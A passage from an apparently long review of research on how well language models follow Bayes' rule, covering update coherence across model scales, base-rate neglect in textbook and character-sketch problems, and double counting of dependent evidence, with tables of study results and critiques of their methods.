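| GPT-2, 0.14B | 0.477 | 64.4% | 0.351 | 2.2 |
| GPT-2, 1.6B | 0.595 | 67.9% | 0.329 | 2.1 |
| Pythia, 0.2B | 0.505 | 63.7% | 0.340 | 2.2 |
| Pythia, 12B | 0.681 | 73.7% | 0.396 | 2.5 |
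| Falcon 3, 1.7B | 0.594 | 70.4% | 0.295 | 2.0 |
| Falcon 3, 10.3B | 0.688 | 74.3% | 0.352 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3, 1.2B | 0.658 | 73.8% | 0.381 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.739 | 74.7% | 0.457 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3.1B | 0.667 | 74.3% | 0.390 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14.8B | 0.743 | 75.8% | 0.482 | 3.0 |

Across all the models they tested, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Within each family, the BCC rose with model size, except between the two largest GPT-2 models. The BCC also rose with scores on six standard benchmarks, and the rise was statistically significant for four of them. Within Pythia, where Imran and colleagues could test the same model at different stages of training, the rise was not statistically significant.

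Even in the best models, about a quarter of the updates went the wrong way. This is less serious than it sounds, because some of the evidence was designed to favour no candidate, and when the expected update is close to zero, its sign is almost arbitrary.

The rise with scale is convincing for small base models, but it doesn't establish that the larger ones reason better. Under Bayes' rule, naming Austen must raise the probability of "social observers" by the same factor as "social observers" raises the probability of Austen. A network would satisfy this if it had only learned which phrases occur together, equally well in both directions. Imran and colleagues suggest testing networks with random weights as a baseline, but a network trained only on word associations would be a more demanding one.

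Even a perfect predictor of text might score below 1, because the likelihood and posterior texts put the two sentences in different orders. One text reads "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading social observers." and the other reads "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is Jane Austen." Bayes' rule would make the two orders equally probable if they were the same event, but as documents they are different events, and one order may be more natural than the other.

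### How much of the shortfall is conservatism?

Taken at face value, the gradients show strong conservatism. Llama 3 8B's gradient of 0.457 means that evidence it considers ten times as probable under one hypothesis moves its odds by a factor of only 2.9. Random error in the measured likelihoods would produce the same pattern, though, because it spreads the points out horizontally and flattens the fitted line:

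measured gradient = b × (variance of the true expected updates) / (variance of the true expected updates + variance of the error)

The published figures limit how large this effect can be. If the likelihoods contain no error, b equals the measured gradient. If error in the likelihoods causes all the scatter, b equals the gradient divided by the square of the BCC, which for Llama 3 8B is 0.457 / 0.739², or 0.84. So if the errors are random and unrelated to each other, the model's true b lies between 0.46 and 0.84, and a likelihood ratio of 10 moves its odds by a factor of between 2.9 and 6.9.

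The same calculation gives upper limits between 0.74 and 0.93 for eight of the ten models in the table, so noise could explain much but not all of their shortfall. For the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models, the limit is above 1, so noise could explain the whole shortfall. Noise also makes the gradient's apparent improvement with scale harder to interpret, because in the Llama, Qwen and Falcon pairs at least half of the rise comes from a tighter correlation rather than from larger updates relative to the expected ones.

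Imran and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they found that the gradient was lower for evidence that the model considered less probable. The evidence ranges from phrases like "subtle irony" to sentences of more than 30 words. Because a sentence's log probability is a sum over its tokens, small errors in each token's probability could add up to a large error for a long sentence, which fits the noise explanation. But conservatism could also increase with the amount of evidence, as Benjamin's review says it does in people. Researchers could test for noise by measuring each likelihood with several wordings and averaging the results. If the gradient rose towards 1, noise would be the main cause.

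*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares a model's updates with likelihoods that have no measurement error. In its simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and the opponent is one of two types, each with fixed probabilities for the actions. The experimenters can calculate the expected update exactly from these probabilities. They estimated the model's credence about the opponent's type from its internal states.

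In the early rounds, the gradient for a post-trained Llama 3.1 70B was close to 1. It later fell below 1, and by round 10 the correlation between expected and observed updates had dropped to less than half its initial value. The models' written credences were less coherent than their internal ones in the early rounds.

The early result suggests that noise flattens the gradients in the novelist test. The evidence is limited because the model is larger and trained differently, and because the researchers fitted the linear readout of its internal states to the opponent's true type. That fitting could correct for a model's tendency to update too little. The later decline is harder to attribute to noise in the likelihoods, because they contain none. Together, the two experiments suggest that conservatism is real but smaller than the gradients of 0.30 to 0.48 imply.

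### An earlier test that found little benefit from scale

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that GPT-4 was hardly more consistent with Bayes' rule than the less capable GPT-3.5-turbo. They asked both models to forecast future events and checked whether related forecasts agreed. A negation check compares the probability of an event with the probability that it doesn't happen, a paraphrase check compares forecasts for two wordings of the same question, and a monotonicity check tests whether forecasts that should move in one direction do so. The table gives the share of strong violations, meaning those above 0.2 on their scale.

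| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The Bayes' rule violations fell a little, and their average size went from 0.28 to 0.25, but the other three improved far more. Fluri and colleagues attributed this to the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Imran and colleagues object that the reversal curse should have spoiled their results too, since their test also compares the two directions.

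They suspect the error measure instead. An average of squared differences between expected and observed updates favours models that make small updates. A model that gives every token the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, so its error is zero and it appears perfectly coherent. Larger updates produce larger errors even when the ratio of observed to expected updates is the same. A model that moves 5 decibans when it should move 10 has four times the squared error of one that moves 2.5 when it should move 5, although both have a gradient of 0.5. When Imran and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, this error measure changed much more than the BCC did.

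The criticism of squared error is correct, but it doesn't explain Fluri and colleagues' results well. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would pass the negation, paraphrase and monotonicity checks as well as the Bayes' rule check. If GPT-4's greater confidence had hidden an improvement on Bayes' rule, it should have held back the other three scores too. A simpler explanation is that Bayes' rule connects four forecasts, two of them conditional, so there are more chances for error.

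The two findings are also compatible because a correlation can rise while the typical error remains large. Llama 3 8B, for example, has one of the highest BCCs but a gradient below one half. The studies also tested different kinds of models, post-trained chat models in one and base models in the other. Scale seems to improve the pattern of a base model's updates, but neither study shows that it makes them accurate. In the coin experiments, the largest Pythia models had no clear advantage.

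### When the exact calculation predicts worse

Coherence would be a poor goal if models predicted better without it. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways for a language model to incorporate evidence into its probabilities. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

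Their measure is the information processing gap, which Chen and colleagues define as the deviation from a Bayesian update. The vocabulary recalls work by the economist Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 treated a method of updating as a rule that turns input information (the prior and the likelihoods) into output information (the posterior). In Zellner's analysis, the information lost is the KL divergence of the reported posterior from the one Bayes' rule gives:

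information lost = Σ over hypotheses of reported probability × log (reported probability / Bayesian probability)

The loss is zero only for the Bayesian posterior. In the scanner problem, where the correct answer is 8.3%, the loss is 0.012 bits for a report of 5% and 2.8 bits for a report of 90%. Unlike the update gradient, the loss shows only the size of an error, not its direction. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) adds that Bayes' rule is uniquely efficient only relative to the chosen measure of information, so a different measure can favour a different rule.

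Chen and colleagues conclude from the heuristic's success that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. Exact updating carries any error in the likelihoods into the answer, whereas a less exact calculation may happen to offset it. Suppose a model estimates that the scanner flags 90% of cracked parts and 10% of sound ones, when the true figures are 60% and 20%. The model's likelihood ratio is 9, but the true ratio is 3. Starting from a prior of 1%, exact updating on the model's figures gives 8.3%, but the correct answer is 2.9%. A model that gives the evidence half its weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 9, which is 3, and gets the correct answer.

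A heuristic can also give a more accurate posterior than a calculation from the model's stated likelihoods. A model's training data may include many texts that give a posterior directly, such as how often people with a certain symptom have a certain disease, but few that give the likelihood, which is how often people with the disease have the symptom. The model's immediate judgment could then draw on better information than its stated likelihoods contain, and calculating the posterior from those likelihoods would discard that information.

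Replacing a model's posterior with the one calculated from its prior and likelihoods makes its probabilities consistent, but it assumes that the prior and likelihoods are right. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this is often a bad assumption, and it might be a bad one for Imran and colleagues' models too. If those models' likelihoods exaggerate the strength of long pieces of evidence, a gradient below 1 could bring their credences closer to the truth.

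### Estimates for the whole and for its parts

Another consistency check needs no likelihoods for evidence, only estimates for a population and its subgroups. The law of total probability requires

p(claim) = Σ over groups of p(group) × p(claim | group)

Suppose a model estimates that 40% of a country's adults support a policy, but also that 50% of those under 45 and 46% of those 45 or older do. These estimates are inconsistent, because the overall figure must lie between 46% and 50%. This requirement is closely related to the martingale property, with a person's age as the evidence. Someone who bet at these odds could face a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

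*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) tests this law by splitting a population in two, splitting each half again, and so on. The researchers prompt a model with a description of each subgroup, combine its answers into an estimate for the whole population, and compare estimates from coarser and finer divisions. They find widespread violations in frontier models across several subject areas.

They also found that the estimate built from fine-grained subgroups was often closer to data from real people than the model's direct estimate for the population, a pattern they call the macro fallacy. It persisted when they split the population differently or asked for a different quantity. Prompting the model to consider subgroups implicitly recovered part of the gain. The models apparently had useful knowledge about subgroups that they didn't fully use when answering about the whole population.

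Here, combining separately elicited numbers works better than asking for the answer directly, while in Chen and colleagues' experiments the exact combination often does worse than the heuristic. This may be because a population estimate is an average, so independent errors in the subgroup estimates partly cancel. Bayes' rule instead multiplies likelihood ratios, so errors accumulate with each piece of evidence, and one badly wrong likelihood can ruin the result. Users who combine a model's probabilities should therefore be more careful when multiplying them than when averaging them.

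### Evidence that should lower a credence or leave it alone

An even weaker requirement concerns only the direction of an update. Supporting evidence should raise the credence in a claim, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested these conditions with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o on science, trivia and arithmetic questions. They asked for an answer with a stated confidence, first without evidence and then with a passage in the prompt. The supporting passages came from the original datasets and the irrelevant ones from other questions. To make the conflicting passages, they replaced each sentence with one that contradicted it. The table gives the average confidence and accuracy on the science questions.

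| Passage | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supporting | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Conflicting | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Both models became more confident with supporting passages, as they should, but less confident with irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5's confidence fell from 85.1% to 71.4% with irrelevant passages. Going by the averages, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 against the answer would produce the same drop. Its accuracy fell by almost the same number of points, so its lower confidence fairly reflected its worse answers. The underlying failure is that irrelevant passages made the answers worse.

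Conflicting passages had a less consistent effect. Across all the ways of measuring confidence, Kim, Kim and Thorne found no significant reduction, except in GPT-4o's stated confidence. On the arithmetic questions, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74% to 93% with a conflicting passage, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

This result may not be the serious violation it appears to be, because the experiment measures confidence in whichever answer the model gives, and that answer can change. If the model switches to a wrong answer because a passage supports it, its higher confidence is in a different claim. This can be correct updating for a reader with good reason to trust the passage. The condition for opposing evidence applies only if the claim is the same before and after the model reads the passage.

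A similar problem affects what Kim, Kim and Thorne call coincidental evidence, passages that reach the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. On the science questions, these passages raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 85% but left its stated confidence almost unchanged, at 84%. Kim, Kim and Thorne interpret this as a failure to handle unreliable evidence. But every guess in the passages was correct, so following them was bound to improve accuracy, and a reader who doesn't know that has no reason to become much more confident. Researchers could test whether the models give such evidence too much weight by asking for the probability of one named answer before and after each passage, and by making the guesses wrong as often as real guesses are.

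## How models use base rates

The coherence tests mostly concerned the evidence coefficient b. The prior coefficient a needs separate tests, because a model can judge evidence well and still show base-rate neglect (a below 1). How well a model uses base rates depends a lot on where the base rate comes from. A textbook problem supplies every number, so the model only has to do the arithmetic. A question about a person or a text may state the base rate but leave the model to judge how strong the evidence is. Most everyday questions don't state the base rate, so the model has to estimate that too. Models that reliably solve textbook problems can still fail badly when the evidence is a description or the base rate is missing.

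### Textbook problems

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, asked chatbots a classic question about how likely a 40-year-old woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. ChatGPT-3.5 answered correctly in March 2023, using Bayes' theorem, but got it wrong in August. Google's Bard wrongly repeated the base rate in March, but used Bayes' theorem and answered correctly in August. GPT-4, which they tested only in August, was also right.

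Each question was apparently asked only once per session, so the reversals could reflect changes to the models or random variation between replies. The chatbot was also prompted to imagine being a human without reference materials, and a model that followed this instruction well would sometimes reproduce human errors.

Talboy and Fuller then removed the numbers from the problem but still asked for a numerical answer. Both GPT models said 10% and Bard said 80%. Talboy and Fuller give 7.7% as the correct answer and count the models' answers as familiar human errors, because 10% is their figure for the base rate and 80% is the test's sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects). But 7.7% is the answer to the version with numbers. Without them, the model has to estimate the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate itself, so no single answer is correct. The figures are also inconsistent,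 because a positive result from a useful test can't lower the probability of cancer from 10% to 7.7%. The 10% may be a slip for 10 women in 1,000, since a prevalence of 1%, with a false-positive rate just under 10%, would give 7.7%.

The best models of 2023 and 2024 made few textbook errors. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models ten classic questions about beliefs, 100 times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Smaller and older models did worse, with Gemini 1.5 Flash giving mostly rational answers to five and Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. These models are now well out of date, and their successors are unlikely to do worse on the same questions.

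The result was more extreme for the base-rate question, which comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper. GPT-4 gave the rational answer in all 100 replies, and Claude 3 Opus gave it in none. At least some of Claude's answers matched neither the rational response nor the usual human one. Because this test used only one question, it is weak evidence of how either model handles base rates in general.

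A bigger worry is that the questions may be in the models' training data. Kahneman and Tversky's problems have circulated for fifty years, usually with the correct answers. Bini and colleagues also asked models to give their choice before a short explanation, which left no room to work out the answer first. The rational answers could therefore be largely memorised.

In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) tested fifteen models on modified versions of problems from earlier studies, with all the necessary numbers in the prompt. The strongest models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better than people, while the weaker ones often misread the question or made arithmetic errors. Li and Rui suspect that models learn from many solved exercises to recognise this type of problem and plug in the numbers.

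Calculating with the base rate in the prompt would be a more useful skill than remembering an answer. If the prevalence in the mammography problem rose from 1% to 30%, the correct answer would rise from 7.7% to 78%, and a model that had only memorised the original answer would be far off. But a model can plug in numbers without understanding when a base rate applies. A harder test would state the prevalence among women who attend routine screening, then ask about a woman whose doctor had already found a lump. The model should then look for a different base rate instead of using the one in the prompt.

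### A stated base rate and a character sketch

*Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning* (2026) gives a version of the engineer problem with new numbers. Of 1,000 people at an event, 996 are lawyers and 4 are engineers, and a short character sketch describes one of them, Jack. The prior odds are 249 to 1 against his being an engineer, so the sketch would have to be 249 times as probable for an engineer as for a lawyer to make the two equally likely. A short sketch is very unlikely to be that diagnostic, but the problem has no exact answer because nobody knows exactly how diagnostic the sketch is.

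Li and Rui avoided this problem as Kahneman and Tversky did, by keeping the description fixed and changing the base rate. Their prompt describes a study of 100 professors, of whom either 75 or 25 work in computer science and the rest in the humanities. It then describes one of them, Jason, and asks for the probability that he is a computer scientist. Because the description's likelihood ratio cancels, the posterior odds in the two versions should differ by a factor of 9. The prior coefficient a is the logarithm of the observed factor divided by the logarithm of 9. The table lists the coefficients calculated from their published figures.

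| | Uninformative description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

(The bottom row combines Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment with later replications, whose base rates were 70% and 30%.)

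People gave the base rate a little under half its proper weight whatever the description said. Most of the models gave it full weight when the description was uninformative and almost none when it fitted a stereotype, a pattern that no single value of *a* can describe. These models seem to switch between answering with the base rate and answering by resemblance, rather than consistently giving the prior a low weight. The full weight in the first column is also less impressive than it seems, because a model can get it just by repeating a number from the prompt.

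GPT-4o's answers changed too little with the base rate. Given a description of a typical computer scientist, it put the probability that the person was a computer scientist at 74% when a quarter of the professors were computer scientists and 78% when three quarters were. By Bayes' rule, the second answer should have been 96% if the first was right, or the first should have been 28% if the second was right.

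A reluctance to state extreme probabilities, which Benjamin warns about, could produce the same pair of answers, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause because GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged over 90% on Kim, Kim and Thorne's science questions.

The neglect also depends on small changes in the prompt's wording. When Li and Rui replaced "indicate" with "compute", or "probability" with "posterior probability", the models worked through Bayes' rule and the bias could disappear. So these models could do the calculation, but the original wording didn't lead them to do it. General warnings seem to help less. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing instructions on judgment problems involving base rates, anchoring, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo. The instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points across all the problems, but this pooled figure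 doesn't show their effect on the base-rate problems alone.

### A stated share of AI-written texts

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measures the same coefficient from token probabilities. Laubrock asked six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were student chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, along with AI-written counterparts of each. One sentence in the prompt stated the share of AI texts in the study.

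Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so the log-odds for every text should rise by ln 16, or about 2.77. In the base models, they rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% of the correct amount. After post-training, they rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount in five of the six models. The exception was OLMo 3 Think, which stayed at a little under half the correct amount.

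These percentages are values of a, because the text is the same in both versions. The next table applies them to a case where the text gives no evidence either way and the stated share rises from 50% to 90%.

| Weight on the base rate | Resulting probability that the text is AI-written |
|---|---|
| 0.06 (lowest base model) | 53% |
| 0.51 (highest base model) | 75% |
| 1 (correct) | 90% |
| 1.3 (lowest of the five that overshoot) | 95% |
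| 3.9 (highest of the five) | 99.98% |

The base models' result agrees with the coin experiments, where Gupta and colleagues found that base models hardly responded to a stated bias. Laubrock measured how well the models' answers separated AI texts from human ones with a score called d′, which is 0 for a judge who can't tell them apart and negative for one who tends to rank them the wrong way round. Many of the models scored close to 0, and several were clearly below it. A judge who can't tell the texts apart should rely on the stated share, so giving it at most half its weight, as the base models did, is a worse error here than it would be for a good judge.

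The overshoot after post-training is harder to interpret because the prompt asked for a one-word answer. As with the coin flips, a token probability near 100% could reflect a sensible guess rather than overconfidence. Laubrock treats the factor of 16 as just a reference point and notes that it applies only if the log odds of the answer represent the model's posterior.

Post-training also makes a model's log odds more extreme in general (sharpening), in response to the texts as well as the base rate. One can correct for this by dividing the shift in log odds caused by the stated share by the standard deviation of the model's log odds across texts of the same kind. With a wording that named the human share first, OLMo 2's shift more than tripled with post-training, from 1.35 to 4.37, but it barely changed relative to the spread across texts (2.5 standard deviations before, 2.4 after). OLMo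 2's larger shift therefore seems to come from general sharpening rather than extra weight on the base rate. Gemma 3 4B's shift grew about 35-fold, from 0.16 to 5.61. General sharpening accounts for a factor of about seven, and extra weight on the base rate accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

Two other findings are hard to reconcile with Bayesian updating under any scaling. The shift should be the same for every text. It nearly was in the base models, but in the post-trained models its standard deviation across texts was up to 3.14, more than the entire correct shift. The order of the two shares should not matter either, but naming the human share before the AI share, with the same numbers, cut the post-trained Gemma 3 4B's shift from 10.65 to 5.61.

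The models made poor use of the texts even though the evidence in them reached the models' internal states. Linear classifiers trained on those states separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Simple word counts did about as well. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by a further 0.34 on average. Laubrock traced this change through the layers of two models by swapping internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions. From the middle of the network onward, the difference lay in the positions after the text, which hold the question and the cue for the answer.

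Labelled examples in the prompt partly corrected this problem. Sixteen examples improved the answers on the chat messages in 8 of 11 conditions, but two examples hardly helped. Post-training isn't always harmful. It corrected answers that several base models got wrong on a different task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true.

Li and Rui's post-trained models neglected the base rate almost completely, while most of Laubrock's overshot it. Li and Rui asked the models for a probability, whereas Laubrock used the token probabilities of a one-word answer. Li and Rui's character sketches also strongly suggested one answer, while Laubrock's texts gave the models little useful evidence, much like the uninformative description of Jason. Post-trained models may rely on the base rate mainly when they have nothing more vivid to use, which would be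 consistent with both results. An experiment could test this by using both measures on the same models and varying the strength of the evidence.

Li and Rui suspect that the neglect comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from pairs of replies, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Because the loss always compares one reply of each kind, it doesn't depend on how common each kind is, and Li and Rui think this may teach models to rely on typical features and disregard frequencies. The argument seems weak, because the frequencies left out are those of good and bad replies, not those of professions or diseases. Laubrock's results also count against it, because the base models gave the stated share too little weight without having had this training.

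### Base rates that the model has to supply

When the prompt doesn't state the base rate, a model's wrong answer can come from a bad prior or a bad update. Suppose a disease affects 2% of patients with a certain complaint, and a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 9. The correct probability after a positive test is 15.5%. One model gives 10% before the test and 50% after it, while another gives 2% before and 50% after. The first updated correctly from a prior that was five times too high. The second had the right prior but updated as if the likelihood ratio were 49. The final probability alone doesn't show which error a model made, but the remedies differ. The first model needs the prevalence, and the second needs either the test's accuracy or help calculating with it.

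Researchers can overlook base rates too. Talboy and Fuller described a shy, withdrawn man called Steve and asked three chatbots which of five occupations he was likely to have. All three chose librarian. Talboy and Fuller count this as an error because, they argue, the five occupations are equally likely without further information. But the description is evidence, even if weak, and the occupations differ in size even if the prompt doesn't say so. A good answer would start from the number of men in each occupation and adjust for the description.

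In their hardest test, Li and Rui described a graduate student called Adam so that he resembled a student of agricultural and veterinary science, and added details meant to keep the description from being diagnostic. The prompt gave no base rates, but there are 4 to 10 times as many business students as students in Adam's apparent field, and 4 to 7 times as many computer science students. Five models estimated the probability that Adam was in each field and, separately, how similar he was to a typical student in it. The probabilities closely followed similarity, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.94. They tended to be lower for fields with higher base rates, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.90.

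This pattern alone doesn't show an error, because a sufficiently diagnostic description should overturn odds of 10 to 1. Li and Rui therefore also asked the models how probable the description was for students inside and outside each field. The likelihood ratios were near 1, so by the models' own estimates the probabilities should have stayed close to the base rates. This is fairly good evidence of base-rate neglect, though the likelihood of a whole character sketch is hard to estimate. The stated likelihoods also correlated strongly with similarity, so the models treated the description as favouring the veterinary field, if only slightly.

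GPT-4o made a separate error in the prior when told to use Bayes' rule. Li and Rui tried four increasingly explicit prompts, and only the last made it calculate step by step. When they asked for the base rate on its own, GPT-4o gave 2% to 4% as the share of students in the veterinary field, but in the calculation it used 10% to 30%. This multiplies the prior odds by 2.7 to 21, so the final answer would be far too high even if every later step were correct.

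Li and Rui describe this as a failure to recall the base rate. Another possibility is that Adam's resemblance to a veterinary student raised the estimate, since GPT-4o already had his description when it estimated how common his field was. If so, multiplying by the likelihoods would count the same evidence twice. Asking for the base rate in a separate conversation, before any description, would avoid the problem. Li and Rui recommend putting the base rate in the prompt, but their own results with Jason suggest that this won't be enough unless the prompt also tells the model to calculate.

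### Doctors, nurses and the judgment of others

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to supply the prior and the likelihoods themselves. The scenario described a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. GPT-4o gave a median probability of about 73% that the man was the doctor, and Claude gave about 67%. The models were then told that one of the two had recently performed surgery.

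Both models moved strongly in the right direction and were roughly as accurate as humans. As in the experiment with infinite likelihood ratios, they nearly always gave a likelihood of zero, in this case for a nurse performing surgery, yet sometimes gave a posterior below 100%. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it had to give the likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it gave them last.

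In a further experiment, the models judged someone else's reasoning. After answering a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, they read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and a person who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated the statement on seven-point scales for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. In a preliminary study, Claude also gave this person nothing, but gave 15 cents to someone who called the man and woman equally likely. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents, respectively. The researchers call this Bayesian hypocrisy, because the models rated others harshly for the kind of inference they had just made themselves.

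The charge fits people better than it fits the models. Someone who thinks that a few nurses perform surgery should still give the base rate some weight. With a prior of 73% for the man and 27% for the woman, and a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability of being the doctor would be 98% for a man who had performed surgery and 88% for a woman who had. But if no nurses perform surgery, both are certainly doctors, and "equally likely" is correct. Given the likelihoods the models themselves assign, they could rate the person's statement as inaccurate without contradicting themselves.

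That defence doesn't apply to the other occupations. In another preliminary study, the person said that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had, and made similar claims about firefighters and construction workers. Plenty of people who aren't butchers carve pigs, so the base rate still matters after the evidence. People judged these claims less harshly than the one about doctors, and their ratings for the construction worker were not significantly negative. Both models rated all three claims well below the midpoint.

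## Repeated, dependent and second-hand evidence

The same sentence can deserve different weight in different prompts. Suppose an inspector who is right about 80% of parts, cracked or sound, says "this part is cracked". That report has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4. From an inspector who is right 55% of the time the ratio is 1.2, and from one who says it about every part it is 1. The ratio also depends on what the prompt already contains. After a first report E1, a second report E2 is worth

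likelihood ratio of E2 = p(E2 | cracked, E1) / p(E2 | sound, E1)

If two inspectors with a likelihood ratio of 4 err independently, the first report (E1) does not change the ratio for the second. Starting from even odds, their two reports give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If the second report is a copy of the first, it will agree whether or not the part is cracked. Its ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at the 80% given by the first report alone, so answering 94% would be double counting.

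A reader can't always tell whether records share a source. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, prove that if the same text could have come from different arrangements of sources, no rule can determine from the text alone which records share a source. The prompt in a fair test of double counting therefore has to specify how the records are related.

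### Reports that share a source

Reports can be partly independent. For example, three newspapers may interview the same witness, who may be mistaken, and each newspaper may misquote the witness. A second article that agrees with the first adds some evidence because it makes a misquotation less likely, but it adds less than a second witness would.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built this situation with known probabilities. A hidden state is 0 or 1, with a prior of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each observe it and are right with probability a (here a reliability, not the prior coefficient). Each source then issues three reports, and each report misstates its source with probability e. They kept the reliability of a single report at 65% and varied the dependence, which is the correlation between the errors of two reports from one source. At zero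 dependence, the sources are always right and errors come only from reports misstating them, so the six reports are independent. At full dependence, no report misstates its source, so each source's three reports are copies. At a dependence of 0.3, each source is right about 75% of the time and each report misstates its source about 20% of the time.

The exact posterior comes from summing the probability of the six reports over the two sources' possible values, once for each state, and applying Bayes' rule. Three agreeing reports from one source raise a probability of 50% to 86% if they are independent, to 74% at a dependence of 0.3, to 69% at 0.6, and to 65% if they are copies. If one source's reports split two to one, they have exactly the same effect as one report, whatever the dependence. The prompt gave the model all the parameters and labelled every report with its source.

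Four commercial models answered 2,976 such problems. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact posterior in all but one or two of them. GPT-6 Luna mostly underreacted. It gave the evidence only 0.28 of its proper weight and repeated the prior more than half the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level of dependence and gave three copies of a report almost as much weight as three independent reports.

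The prompt supplied every number, so this tests calculation more than judgment. The two accurate models also ran with reasoning switched on, and the other two without it. In a later run with instructions not to show reasoning, Haiku's exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. In another run, Shao and colleagues withheld the parameters and described the dependence in words. Opus and Sol still gave dependent reports less weight, but they matched the exact posterior in only 319 and 435 of 998 problems. Some mismatch was unavoidable because the exact posterior depended on the withheld parameters.

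A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and ignore the others. This rule is correct only when the other reports are copies. If all six reports agree and are independent, the correct answer from even odds is 98%, but the rule gives 78%. The table shows how the instruction affected Haiku. Weights are in units of one independent report, and errors are root-mean-square distances from the exact posterior, in percentage points.

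| Dependence | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight without the instruction | Haiku's error without the instruction | Haiku's error with it | Error of the rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 11.8 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 17.7 | 3.2 | 0 |

Haiku followed the rule in most problems, so its answers there had the rule's error instead of its own. This raised its error when the reports were independent and greatly reduced it when they were copies. Opus and Sol already had almost no error, so following the rule perfectly could only make them less accurate. With independent reports, their typical error rose from nearly zero to 21 points.

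Luna, by contrast, matched the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 problems with independent reports, and in 164 of those that answer was just the prior. Yet its typical error fell from 28 to 25 points, apparently because the instruction made it rely less on the prior. Whether a model follows an instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction helps. A milder note, stating that copies add nothing and that the value of other reports depends on how they arose, did almost no harm to any of the four models. But when the reports were copies, it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did.

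Shao and colleagues also replaced one report with a new report, a verbatim copy or a paraphrase. Opus and Sol updated by the correct amount for the new report and responded almost identically to copies and paraphrases. Haiku updated 1.2 to 2.8 times as much as it should have for a new report.

### The layout of the records

Systems that search the web or a database before answering usually paste the results into the prompt as a list of records. Software decides where one record ends and the next begins, and Liu and colleagues tested whether this decision changes the answer. They presented the same four 40-word passages, all supporting one side of a disputed question, either as one record or as four, and compared the probabilities a model gave to two prewritten answers.

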